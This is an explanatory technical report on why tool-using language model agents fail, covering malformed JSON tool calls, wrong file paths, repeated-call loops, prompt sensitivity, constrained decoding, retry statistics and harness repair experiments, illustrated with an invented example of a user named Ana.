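# Why tool-using language model agents break: malformed outputs, wrong file paths, loops and sensitivity to wording

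## How a tool-using agent works and the four ways it breaks

A language model agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until the task is over or something stops it. Each action is a request to a tool, which is ordinary software such as a search engine, a command line or a function that edits a file. The model produces only text. A second program, the harness, builds the model's input, reads its output, runs the tools and controls when the loop stops. Many developers build their harness with a framework, a reusable library such as LangChain, CrewAI or AutoGen.

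Text is an awkward medium for controlling software, and four problems recur. The harness may be unable to read what the model wrote (malformed output). A request may be readable but pointless, or target the wrong file. The agent may repeat itself without making progress (a loop failure). Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning may also change the outcome of a task (prompt sensitivity).

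### One turn of the loop

The harness starts with a list of messages (the developer's instructions, the user's request) and a description of each tool. A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, so the harness flattens everything into one string. It follows a rule called the chat template, which sets the markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. Templates differ from model to model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, shows that two models built from Mistral-7B expect different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse.

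The tool descriptions usually come in JSON, a text format for structured data. A JSON object sits between curly braces and holds pairs of a name and a value, with the name in double quotes; a value can be text, a number, a list or another object. The format is unforgiving: with one brace missing or one comma too many, a standard JSON reader returns an error and nothing else. A schema is a JSON object that lists which arguments a tool takes and of what types. Here is one for a tool that edits files:

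```json
{
  "name": "replace_text",
  "description": "Replace a piece of text in a file.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string", "description": "File to change"},
      "old":  {"type": "string", "description": "Text to find"},
      "new":  {"type": "string", "description": "Text to put there"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old", "new"]
  }
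}
```

This is all the model has to go on. As Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* points out, the model never sees the code inside the function, so a vague description in the schema leaves it guessing. A valid tool call names the tool and fills in the arguments:

```json
{"name": "replace_text",
 "arguments": {"path": "config/settings.toml",
               "old": "timeout = 30",
               "new": "timeout = 60"}}
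```

At this point no file has been read or changed, because, as Hugging Face's *Tool use* puts it, "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." The parser, which is part of the harness, first has to find and read the tool call in the model's text. Then the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the list of messages, and sends the whole list through the template again.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when the harness hits a limit on steps, time or money. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) at Princeton built SWE-agent, a programming agent with a budget of four dollars per task. When a run went over budget, the harness submitted whatever edits existed. The harness answered malformed output with an error message and a request to try again, and later deleted all but the first of those messages from the history. It also cut every tool result older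 than the last five down to one line, so the harness partly determined what the model could see of its own run.

### An invented example with all four failures

In this invented example, Ana asks an agent to raise a timeout in her web shop from 30 to 60 seconds. The project is in the folder `/home/ana/shop`, and the setting is in `config/settings.toml` inside it. The harness allows ten steps.

In step one the model writes the call shown above but leaves off the last closing brace. A human reader would hardly notice, but the parser rejects the call because it reaches the end of the text with an object still open. The harness then appends an error message.

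In step two the model writes the call again, with the brace. The call is now valid JSON and matches the schema. But `config/settings.toml` is a relative path, so the tool looks for it starting from the folder where it runs. Ana launched the harness from `/home/ana`, one level too high, so the tool looks for `/home/ana/config/settings.toml` and returns "File not found". If Ana had kept another project's settings at that path, with the same line in them, the tool would have changed the wrong file and reported success.

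From step three to step ten, the model writes the identical call eight more times, until the step limit ends the run. Only the history changes between attempts, gaining another copy of the call and the error each time.

Ana now rewords one sentence of her instructions. "The project is in /home/ana/shop; change files there" becomes "Change files in the project, which is in /home/ana/shop". The information is the same, but this time the model writes the full path, starting from the top of the file system, and the edit succeeds on the first attempt. Ana can't know whether the new wording fixed the agent. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and one run with each wording isn't enough to separate the effect of the wording from luck.

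### Plain text and native function calling

Developers can get a tool call from a model in two ways. In the older method, the prompt describes a format in words or examples, the model follows it in its ordinary output, and the harness searches that output for the call. With native function calling, the vendor has already trained the model to write calls in a particular format. The developer passes the tool schemas in a separate API field, and the API returns the call separately from the rest of the answer.

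The difference is smaller than it looks, because a native call is still text when it leaves the model. *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* documents the format for one of Google's open models, in which special markers enclose the tool's name and arguments, and a program has to extract them. Grace Ableidinger and Sawyer Bowerman of Red Hat, a company that offers software for running models, give three ways in which different models might write the same weather request: JSON inside a tag, bare JSON that labels the arguments "parameters", and something that resembles a line of program code. A parser for one of these formats may miss a call written in another. It may also find the call but not the label it needs, and run the tool with empty values without producing an error. Ableidinger and Bowerman explain how such a failure can happen but give no counts of how often it does.

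Native calling is not better on every measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a result from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. On tasks in the test's multiple-function category, models in native mode averaged about 77.5 errors in which they made the wrong number of calls, compared with 21 for models that worked from a prompt. Albayaydh and colleagues interpret this as one set of errors replacing another.

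### From ReAct to enforced schemas

The loop in its present form goes back to October 2022, when Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave Google's PaLM-540B model a handful of worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternated in plain text. For questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model could search for a page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. It got 27.4% of them exactly right, against 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without any tools, so the gain there was modest at best. (In a text-based household game the advantage over earlier trained systems was 34 percentage points.)

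Yao and colleagues already saw loops in a sample of 50 wrong answers. They attributed 47% of these to faulty reasoning, a category that included a frequent pattern of the model repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They capped runs on these questions at seven steps because more did not help, and fewer than 1% of the runs that ended in a correct answer had taken seven. They described their method as robust to the choice of examples in the prompt, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later reported that trivial changes to those examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt it, and attributed its success mostly to how closely the examples resembled the task.

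In spring 2023 two hobby-scale projects, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, made autonomous agents famous. BabyAGI's creator, Nakajima, was an investor rather than a software developer, according to Fortune (2023), and was surprised that other people ran the code. Auto-GPT's source code required every answer to be a JSON object with a command and a set of "thoughts". If an answer was not valid JSON, the code tried to fix bad escape characters, put missing quotes around names, balance the braces and cut away everything outside the outermost pair. If these repairs failed, it sent the text to a GPT model for correction and logged a warning that the user's prompt was probably "confusing the AI", with the advice to change it "slightly". An early bug report titled "Invalid JSON" has a high-priority label and 96 comments in the index kept by Ecosyste.ms. The agents also got stuck in loops. A developer named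 Omar told Fast Company Middle East that they could not recognise "I'm going in a loop", and a reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both projects and found no practical job that they did well.

OpenAI introduced native function calling on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two models trained to detect when a function is needed and to answer with JSON that fits the function's description. The programmer Willison (2023) recognised this as the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out. A year later, he noted that the output usually matched the schema but was not guaranteed to, and might not even be JSON.

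That changed in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that gpt-4-0613, one of the two models from the 2023 launch, followed complex schemas in under 40% of the company's test cases. Training alone brought a newer model to 93%, and constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, raised that to 100%. Output can still violate the schema if the model refuses a request or hits a length limit halfway. According to OpenAI's help pages, the guarantee also holds only for developers who turn on strict mode and keep to a supported subset of JSON Schema. Even when the output follows the schema, its values can be wrong. In Ana's case, strict mode would have supplied the missing brace but would not have corrected the path, because `config/settings.toml` is a valid string.

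### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Today's best agents are much more capable than Auto-GPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary desktop software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An agent that often produced malformed tool calls would not score that high. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require gathering context and using tools, and the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

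The remaining weakness seems to be mostly in judgment. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of such models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The evaluation group METR found something similar with a harder test. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Failure rates measured on models from 2023 or 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the best models now. They may be a better guide to the small, cheap or self-hosted models that many people run, and improving the model does not fix a fault in the parser.

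### Model, harness or measurement

Nearly every failure of this kind has three possible explanations, and Ana's first run fits all of them. The model may be too weak, in which case a stronger one would have closed the brace and, after "File not found", listed the folder instead of trying again. The harness may be at fault, since it did not state the folder it was running in, returned an error without the full path, and allowed the same call nine times. Ana could also doubt the measurement, because two runs are hardly enough to show that the agent is unreliable, let alone that a sentence fixed the problem.

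An early experiment strongly supports the harness explanation. Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed (GPT-4 Turbo) and replaced the usual Linux command line with a small set of commands designed for language models, including a file viewer and an editor that rejected edits containing syntax errors. The agent solved 18% of 300 software repair tasks. Their headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is over a command-line agent that had no worked demonstration in its prompt. When both agents had one, the gap was 7 points (18% against 11%), which is still large given that the model was the same. Removing only the special edit command lowered the solve rate by 7.7 points.

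Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on the same tasks and found that the average score changed little, while the outcome of a single task could change considerably. The result of one task, which is what Ana looked at, is therefore noisier than the average. Albayaydh and colleagues treat flawed measurement as a separate category from the agents' real limitations. It includes test questions that have leaked into training data and test suites too weak to catch wrong answers.

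The explanations are also hard to separate. A capable model can work around a bad error message, and a forgiving parser can hide a model's formatting mistakes, so a score measures the model and its harness together. OpenAI updated its Codex harness when it launched GPT-6 Astra, so the 1.9-fold gain in speed it reports on a web-browsing test reflects both changes.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) divides problems into levels, which helps to locate a fault more exactly. A framework-level bug is a defect in the library's own source code, present whatever the model's abilities. Ana's missing brace would have been one if a library had cut off the last character of the model's output. An application-level bug comes from a developer misusing the library or writing faulty logic. Launching the harness from the wrong folder is an error at this level. In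 a task-level failure, all the code works as intended and the agent still misses its objective. The eight repeated calls, made with a readable error message in view, are behaviour at this level. The paper also separates the fault, which is the defect in code or configuration, from the failure, which is the wrong behaviour someone observes. This matters because the same failure can come from different faults, just as a missing brace looks the same on the screen whether the model never wrote it or the library lost it.

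Some kinds of evidence distinguish these cases better than others. A formal argument can show what must happen under its assumptions, but not whether real agents meet them. Controlled experiments isolate a cause, but often use tasks simpler than real work. Labelled records of runs show the share of each type of failure in one collection, but depend on the labeller's judgment. A bug report with a confirmed fix can trace a fault to a line of code, and a case report can prove that an accident is possible, but neither shows how often the problem occurs. Logs of daily use provide rates but seldom reveal causes. Only repeated runs can distinguish a real difference from chance.

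## What can be worked out on paper: valid syntax, accumulating errors and retries

Grammar rules and arithmetic are enough to predict some of an agent's behaviour before anyone runs it. A developer can be sure that no finished tool call will lack a brace, or estimate how often a 50-step run will reach the end. But these predictions depend on assumptions that real agents often violate.

### How constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax

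At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one. Constrained decoding limits the choice to tokens that a grammar allows. The grammar is a set of rules that defines all valid outputs, and for a tool call, the software compiles it from the tool's schema. A parser follows the output as it grows and determines which tokens may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the method for any model whose token probabilities the developer can read. OpenAI's API did not expose these probabilities at the time, so developers who used it could not add the constraint themselves.

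The test for each token looks ahead. A token passes if at least one continuation leads from it to a valid complete output, as Kato and Tarashima define it in *TruncProof* (2026). The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero (this is the "mask") and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Write y for the output so far, p for the model's own probabilities and q for the constrained ones:

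```text
A(y) = all tokens v such that y, then v, then some continuation is a valid output
Z(y) = the sum of p(u | y) over all tokens u in A(y)

q(v | y) = p(v | y) / Z(y)    if v is in A(y)
q(v | y) = 0                  otherwise
```

When Ana's agent left off the last brace, it had closed the inner object but not the outer one. Suppose the model assigned 60% to ending the output there, 30% to a closing brace and 10% to a space, which JSON permits between symbols. Ending there would be invalid, so the probability of that option drops to zero. The other two keep their proportions, so the brace rises to 0.30/0.40 = 75% and the space to 25%.

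An empty output can still be extended into a valid one, and each permitted token preserves that property. The end marker is permitted only once the output is complete, so any output that finishes with it fits the grammar, however bad the model is. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states a version of this as a proposition.

### Where the guarantee stops

A valid call can still contain a wrong path, as in Ana's case. The guarantee also covers only outputs that finish. A model can keep writing opening brackets in a nested list without breaking a syntax rule, because they could all still be closed later. If it reaches the token limit before closing them, the harness receives an incomplete output.

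Better masks can fix this. For each candidate token, Kato and Tarashima's method estimates the fewest further tokens needed to complete the JSON, and blocks the candidate if the completed output would exceed the token limit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that the exact version of such a mask is the least restrictive possible for grammars that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. If the mask allowed any more tokens, some model would produce invalid output. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, give a similar guarantee for grammars with unlimited nesting, provided their method can find a short enough valid output at the start.

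This may be a bad tradeoff for an agent. A call cut off at the limit fails to parse, so the harness detects the error, but a call shortened to fit the limit can be valid JSON containing only half a path or half a replacement text, and the tool will run it.

The grammar may also differ from the schema the developer wrote. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that turn schemas into masks. Such a program is over-constrained if it blocks valid outputs and under-constrained if it lets invalid ones through. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. By contrast, OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of one collection of hard schemas, but every output for those schemas complied.

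Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same main exceptions as OpenAI's guide of the same name, refusals and the token limit, and adds another. If a schema lists the permitted values of an argument, the model may return one with different capitalisation without triggering an error. It could return "Shop Settings" for a folder listed as "Shop settings", and on most Linux machines that is a different folder. Anthropic's service also rejects limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. Its helper libraries move such limits into the argument's description, where they serve only as advice to the model, and some of the libraries check the answer afterwards.

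### Why a mask can change the answer

Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the correct answer to a sum is 89000, the grammar permits only digits, and the model is likely to write "89,000". The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then write 890000, ten times the correct answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. After "89", the model gives 90% to a comma, 4% to the token "000" and 6% to the token "0". After "890", it gives 95% to a comma and 5% to "000". A comma is always followed by "000", and then the output ends. The last column holds the model's own distribution over whole outputs, with the invalid ones removed and the rest rescaled, which is presumably what the developer wanted.

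| Output | No mask | Mask at each token | Condition on the whole output being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 890,000 | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 89000 | 4% | 40% | 93% |
| 890000 | 0.3% | 60% | 7% |

With the mask, the choice between "000" and "0" depends only on their immediate probabilities, 4% and 6%, so the wrong branch, "0", is favoured. After "0" the model would nearly always have written a comma, which the grammar doesn't allow, so very little of that 6% belongs to valid outputs.

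Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking equals conditioning exactly when every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid output if the model continues freely. To correct the mask, a decoder would multiply each token's probability by that chance before rescaling. In the example this gives 0.04 × 1 against 0.06 × 0.05, which is the 93 to 7 in the last column. Nie and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, computing the chance exactly is intractable for general nested grammars.

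The distortion can be large even when a model picks every digit at random. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the valid outputs are 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. The random model should produce 00000 once in 17 valid outputs. With a mask it does so half the time, because half of its outputs start with 0 and the mask then allows only zeros. Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate the missing correction from the parser's state, which takes little compute but is approximate.

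### Whether masking can make answers worse

All this might suggest that masking lowers accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. They hold the prompt and the model's preceding reasoning fixed and mask only the final answer. They also assume that the correct answer fits the grammar, and that an answer in any other format counts as wrong. The probability of the correct answer is then its old probability divided by the values of Z along its path:

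```text
q(correct) = p(correct) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)  ≥  p(correct)
```

Each Z is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed one, so dividing by it never makes the result smaller. In the example, Z is 0.10 after "89" and 1 afterwards, so the mask helps by raising the chance of 89000 from 4% to 40%, even though it distorts the distribution.

Whether constrained decoding helps depends largely on how the harness handles answers in the wrong format. If the parser strips out commas, the unconstrained model is right 94% of the time (90% plus 4%), and the mask cuts that to 40%. A strict parser meets Nguyen and colleagues' condition, but a lenient one, like Auto-GPT's early repair code, may not. The proof does not cover adding constrained decoding to a harness that already repairs most malformed output. The safest course is to ask in the prompt for exactly the format that the grammar enforces, which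 makes the model unlikely to produce the comma.

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove, by contrast, that a strict grammar can limit which problems a model can solve. They consider grammars that allow only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", so the model must answer without writing any intermediate steps. Earlier work in complexity theory had shown that a model with a fixed number of layers can compute in a single step only what a circuit of fixed depth can, however long the input. Such circuits probably can't determine whether a directed graph contains a route from one point to another, though the proof assumes that two complexity classes differ, which nearly everyone expects but nobody has shown. If the same kind of model may first write intermediate steps, it can simulate an ordinary computer for as many steps as it writes, which removes the limit. Banerjee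 and colleagues therefore extend the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer, and constrain only the answer.

The two proofs are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues keep the reasoning and mask only what follows it, while Banerjee and colleagues show what a model loses if the grammar removes the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt. Geng and colleagues used a JSON format with a "reasoning" field before the answer and measured small gains from masking on most of their tests.

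For tool calls, the limit matters mostly when the arguments are short and come from a fixed set, as in a tool that accepts only "approve" or "reject". Ana's editing tool accepts free text, so it has infinitely many valid calls and the proof does not strictly apply, although a file path is not a sensible place for an agent to reason. The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded size, so it does not show that a large model fails on any particular graph. Developers can avoid the problem by letting the model think before it makes the call. Anthropic's guide recommends its separate thinking feature and advises against a schema field for step-by-step reasoning, because such a field may trigger a refusal.

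### Errors over a long run

Suppose every call is valid and the agent makes only ordinary mistakes. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step run succeeds 60.5% of the time. At 98%, it succeeds 36.4% of the time, a drop of 24 percentage points.

If the agent notices and corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage instead of 2%, and the chance of getting through 50 steps without any is about 90% (0.998^50). A harness that returns clear error messages can therefore help as much as a model that makes a tenth of the mistakes. This works only for errors that somebody notices, such as a missing brace that triggers an error message. An edit to the wrong file can be reported as a success.

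Zhanfu Yang of Rutgers University (not the Yang who built SWE-agent) uses the same formula in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) and calls independence within an attempt a simplification. It is quite a big one, since Ana's agent failed at step two and then at every later step for the same reason. At the same error rate per step, errors that cluster like this spoil fewer runs than errors that are spread out. In 1,000 runs of 50 steps, an error rate of 2% means about 1,000 errors. These leave 364 runs clean if they are spread at random, but 900 if they come in loops of ten, which spoil only 100 runs.

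Steps also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect and can make whole runs fail more often than the average error rate suggests. A run with 49 steps that never fail and one that always fails has an average reliability of 98% per step and a success rate of zero. An error rate per step, taken from a log or a benchmark, is therefore of little use for predicting the success of whole runs without knowing which steps fail. The formula is still useful as a warning that an error rate that looks negligible on one call may matter over fifty.

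### Success in one of k runs, and in all of them

Developers can also repeat the whole run. Two measures describe the result. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability p and runs are independent, then:

```text
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who has a reliable test and can throw away seven bad attempts, while pass^8 suits a company whose agent handles the same kind of refund eight times a day with nobody checking.

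These figures assume that p is 90% on every task. Benchmarks report an average, and an average of 90% could also come from an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. That agent's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. When tasks differ in difficulty, using the average in the formulas overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k.

The effect is large in practice. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, with eight independent attempts per chain. On average, the models completed between 39% and 67% of chains per attempt. For a model at 39%, the formula predicts that eight attempts would complete 98% of the chains, but even the best of the ten models reached only 84%. Some chains are hard for every model. All ten failed 44 of the chains on the first attempt, whereas the expected number would have been 0.2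 if they had failed independently of each other.

### Retries that still see the failed attempt

There is another reason why retries may disappoint. An agent that tries again in the same conversation has its failed attempt in front of it, and may do worse because of it. Yang's context-contaminated restart model puts this into a formula. A task has T steps. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. On every later attempt the error rate is a higher ε₁, and the chance of success falls to p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. Within K attempts, the agent succeeds with probability:

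```text
p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]
```

The first term is the probability of succeeding on the first attempt. The second is the probability that the first attempt fails and at least one of the K − 1 contaminated retries succeeds. If ε₁ equals ε₀, the formula reduces to ordinary pass@k.

Yang fits the model to figures from the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. The agent was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that human developers have checked. It resolved 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If retries were independent and as likely to succeed as the first attempt, it would have resolved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three, which is 17.4 points too high. The actual result implies that each retry succeeds only 11.3% of the time. Yang assumes eight steps per task, which makes the error rate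 per step 3.4% on the first attempt and 23.9% on retries, a "cascade ratio" of 7.1. With 50 steps the ratio would be 7.8, so it depends only slightly on that assumption.

This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but the calculation solves for one unknown (p₁) from one number (81.2%), so it was bound to fit. Verdent describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not mention whether the failed attempts stayed in the agent's context. Yang also lists two agents that started afresh each time, so contamination was impossible. The formula for independent attempts is off by even more for these agents, by 37 points for USEagent and 35 for OpenHands over five attempts. Yang attributes those gaps to differences in task difficulty.

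Difficulty alone could explain Verdent's figures too. Suppose the agent can solve 81.2% of the issues, each with a 93.7% chance per attempt, and can never solve the rest. Clean, independent retries then give 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, as observed, with a cascade ratio of 1. More attempts would distinguish the two explanations. With ten, Yang's model predicts about 92%, while the difficulty explanation predicts 81.2%. A more direct test would be to run the same tasks twice, once with the failed attempts left in the context and once without.

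Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry. In Yang's mathematical model this must help, because Yang assumes that contaminated attempts are worse. (The proofs of several later theorems, including one on the best number of steps per attempt, contain sign errors, so the success formula is the part to rely on.) In practice, if the decoder always takes the most probable token, restarting from the same context produces the same output and the same failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that clean restarts made small models repeat the same failed call 2.6 times as often. Retries can raise pass@k only if they differ from the first attempt, through random sampling or a change in the context.

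## Experiments on malformed output

Malformed output takes a few recurring forms. In these invented examples, the model tries and fails to call Ana's editing tool, `replace_text`, which takes the arguments `path`, `old` and `new`.

| Form | Example | What happens in a strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | A correct call between two lines of three backticks, as Markdown sets off code | The JSON reader stops at the first backtick |
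| Missing brace | A call without its last `}` | The JSON reader reaches the end with an object still open |
| Wrong argument name | `"file_path"` instead of `"path"` | The call is valid JSON but violates the schema |
| Invented tool | A call to `edit_file` | The harness finds no tool of that name |
| Empty reply | No text at all | The parser has nothing to read |

How often models produce malformed output depends heavily on the format the developer asks for. Nguyen and colleagues had ten open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, join the last letters of eight names and reply with a JSON object containing their reasoning and then the answer. Without constrained decoding, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B never wrote anything the parser accepted. Qwen3-4B always did, while the much larger Qwen3.5-27B did so 82% of the time. In another test, the models could reason in ordinary text and put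 only the answer into JSON at the end. Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B then produced output the parser accepted almost every time, though Qwen3.5-2B fell from 99.6% to 68%.

These rates also depend on the parser. Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it put a correct object inside a code fence or after a long explanation, because the prompt had asked for the bare object. Many harnesses would accept either, so a success rate of zero does not mean the model can't write JSON.

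### Repair by the harness

One remedy is to correct the output after the model writes it. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) describes an agent that uses GPT-3.5 to fix bugs in Java programs. Its harness compares the tool name in each reply with the names of the real tools, and accepts a match if one name contains the other or if the two are spelled almost identically. It treats argument names the same way, so `path` becomes `file_path`. Then it tries to replace invalid values, for example by swapping a file path that does not exist for one that does. If it finds no match, or several, it tells the model about the problem and starts a new turn.

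The agent fixed 164 of 835 bugs, but it is unclear how much the repair step contributed, because Bouzenia and colleagues did not test the agent without it. They did remove several other parts of the system, one at a time, on a sample of 100 bugs. In one of these tests, the prompt kept new information for only one turn. Correct fixes fell from 21 to 6, and the agent used wrong file and function names. A harness can therefore prevent some bad arguments by keeping the right names in the prompt, which is safer than guessing them afterwards.

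Replacing a path is riskier than correcting an argument's name. `path` and `file_path` almost certainly mean the same thing, but two files with similar paths are usually not interchangeable. If Ana's harness swapped the missing `/home/ana/config/settings.toml` for the most similar path that exists, it might find her shop's settings or another project's. RepairAgent has some protection against this because it runs the project's tests after every edit and undoes the edit if they fail, but Ana's agent has no such check.

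When output is malformed, Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent harness prompts the model to try again instead of repairing the output by guesswork. Each retry requires another model call, but the model makes the correction itself and may still be able to produce the intended action.

Guessing which tool a model meant also seems to help little. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on RoTBench, a tool-use benchmark with 105 test cases. When a model named a tool that did not exist, a search program replaced it with the real tool whose name shared the most words. For single requests, this raised the share of correct tool choices from 12.4% to 14.3% for one model and left it unchanged for the other three.

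An empty reply contains nothing to repair, so the harness can only ask again. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system in which several agents work in turn on a clinician's question. They tested it on 525 cases, and in the worst run 20 replies came back empty. After they added automatic retries and made several other changes to the engine, the number fell to 1. A single retry could achieve that if attempts were independent. With 3.8% of attempts coming back empty, two in a row would be empty in about 0.15% of cases, or 0.8 cases out of 525. However, the engine now also writes a substitute message when every retry fails, so some of the improvement could come from failures that are no longer counted as empty replies. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for the company that makes the engine.

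The same system had a fault that produced no error. One of its agents reads the case, chooses a generalist or a specialist in gastroenterology, ophthalmology or neurology, and returns the choice as JSON. Models often put the JSON inside a code fence, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The engine could not parse the fenced JSON, so it discarded the choice and followed a default route. The clinician would still have received an answer, with no sign that the routing had failed. Cruz and Rey-Blanco fixed this by stripping the fence before parsing.

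Successful repairs can hide problems too. If the harness logs only the repaired calls, the model appears to make no formatting mistakes, and a developer won't notice when a new model version makes more of them. The developer also can't tell later whether the model or the harness chose a file. Logging the raw output next to the repaired call avoids both problems.

### What constrained decoding can enforce

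Constrained decoding makes most of these repairs unnecessary, provided the engine (the program that turns a schema into a mask) can handle the schema. To measure how often engines can, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and ran most of them through six engines. The open-source engines all used the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and had 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate the output. OpenAI's and Google's services used their own models. The table shows the percentage of schemas in four of the collections for which each engine, except Google's, produced compliant output.

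| Collection | No mask | Guidance | Llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| Kubernetes (server management) | 56 | 91 | 76 | 7 | 57 | 21 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

For ordinary function calls, even a model with one billion parameters complied 90% of the time without help, and the open-source engines added 3 to 6 percentage points. Both the gain and the differences between engines were much larger on complicated schemas.

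The low scores have different causes. OpenAI's service rejected most of the complicated schemas. Outlines accepted many more but often ran out of time, which is why it sometimes did worse than no mask. Both failures give the developer an error to act on, whereas an engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it gives no warning.

These results date from early 2025, and engines change quickly. The team also published the benchmark under the Guidance project's account, so Guidance's lead deserves some caution. For function calls, Guidance was faster than generation without a mask, taking about 6 milliseconds per token compared with 15, because it fills in tokens directly when the schema leaves only one option. Outlines took 30 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

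### Whether enforcement makes answers worse

A valid call is useful only if its contents are right, and experiments seem to conflict on whether requiring structured output makes the contents less accurate. The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which, according to Nguyen and colleagues, found that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside a JSON schema instead of in ordinary text. Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that inadequate prompts and poorly designed schemas explained the loss.

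Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes both the format the model reasons in and whether a mask enforces that format. Geng and colleagues kept the JSON format and only switched the mask on and off. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on three of the disputed tasks: joining the last letters of names, tracking objects that people swap, and school arithmetic. On every task, the model scored at least as well with each of the four open-source masking engines as it did without a mask, and the largest gain was 3.7 points.

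Nguyen and colleagues tested both changes, and their results suggest that the format causes the loss in accuracy. With a mask in both cases, Llama3-8B joined the last letters of four names correctly 2% of the time when it reasoned inside JSON, and 71% of the time when it reasoned freely and put only the answer into JSON. So the loss that Tam and colleagues found is real for some models, but it is much smaller for newer ones. Qwen3.5-9B scored 89% inside JSON and 93% with free reasoning, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. When the format stayed the same, adding a mask never lowered a model's average score on the arithmetic or last-letter tasks.

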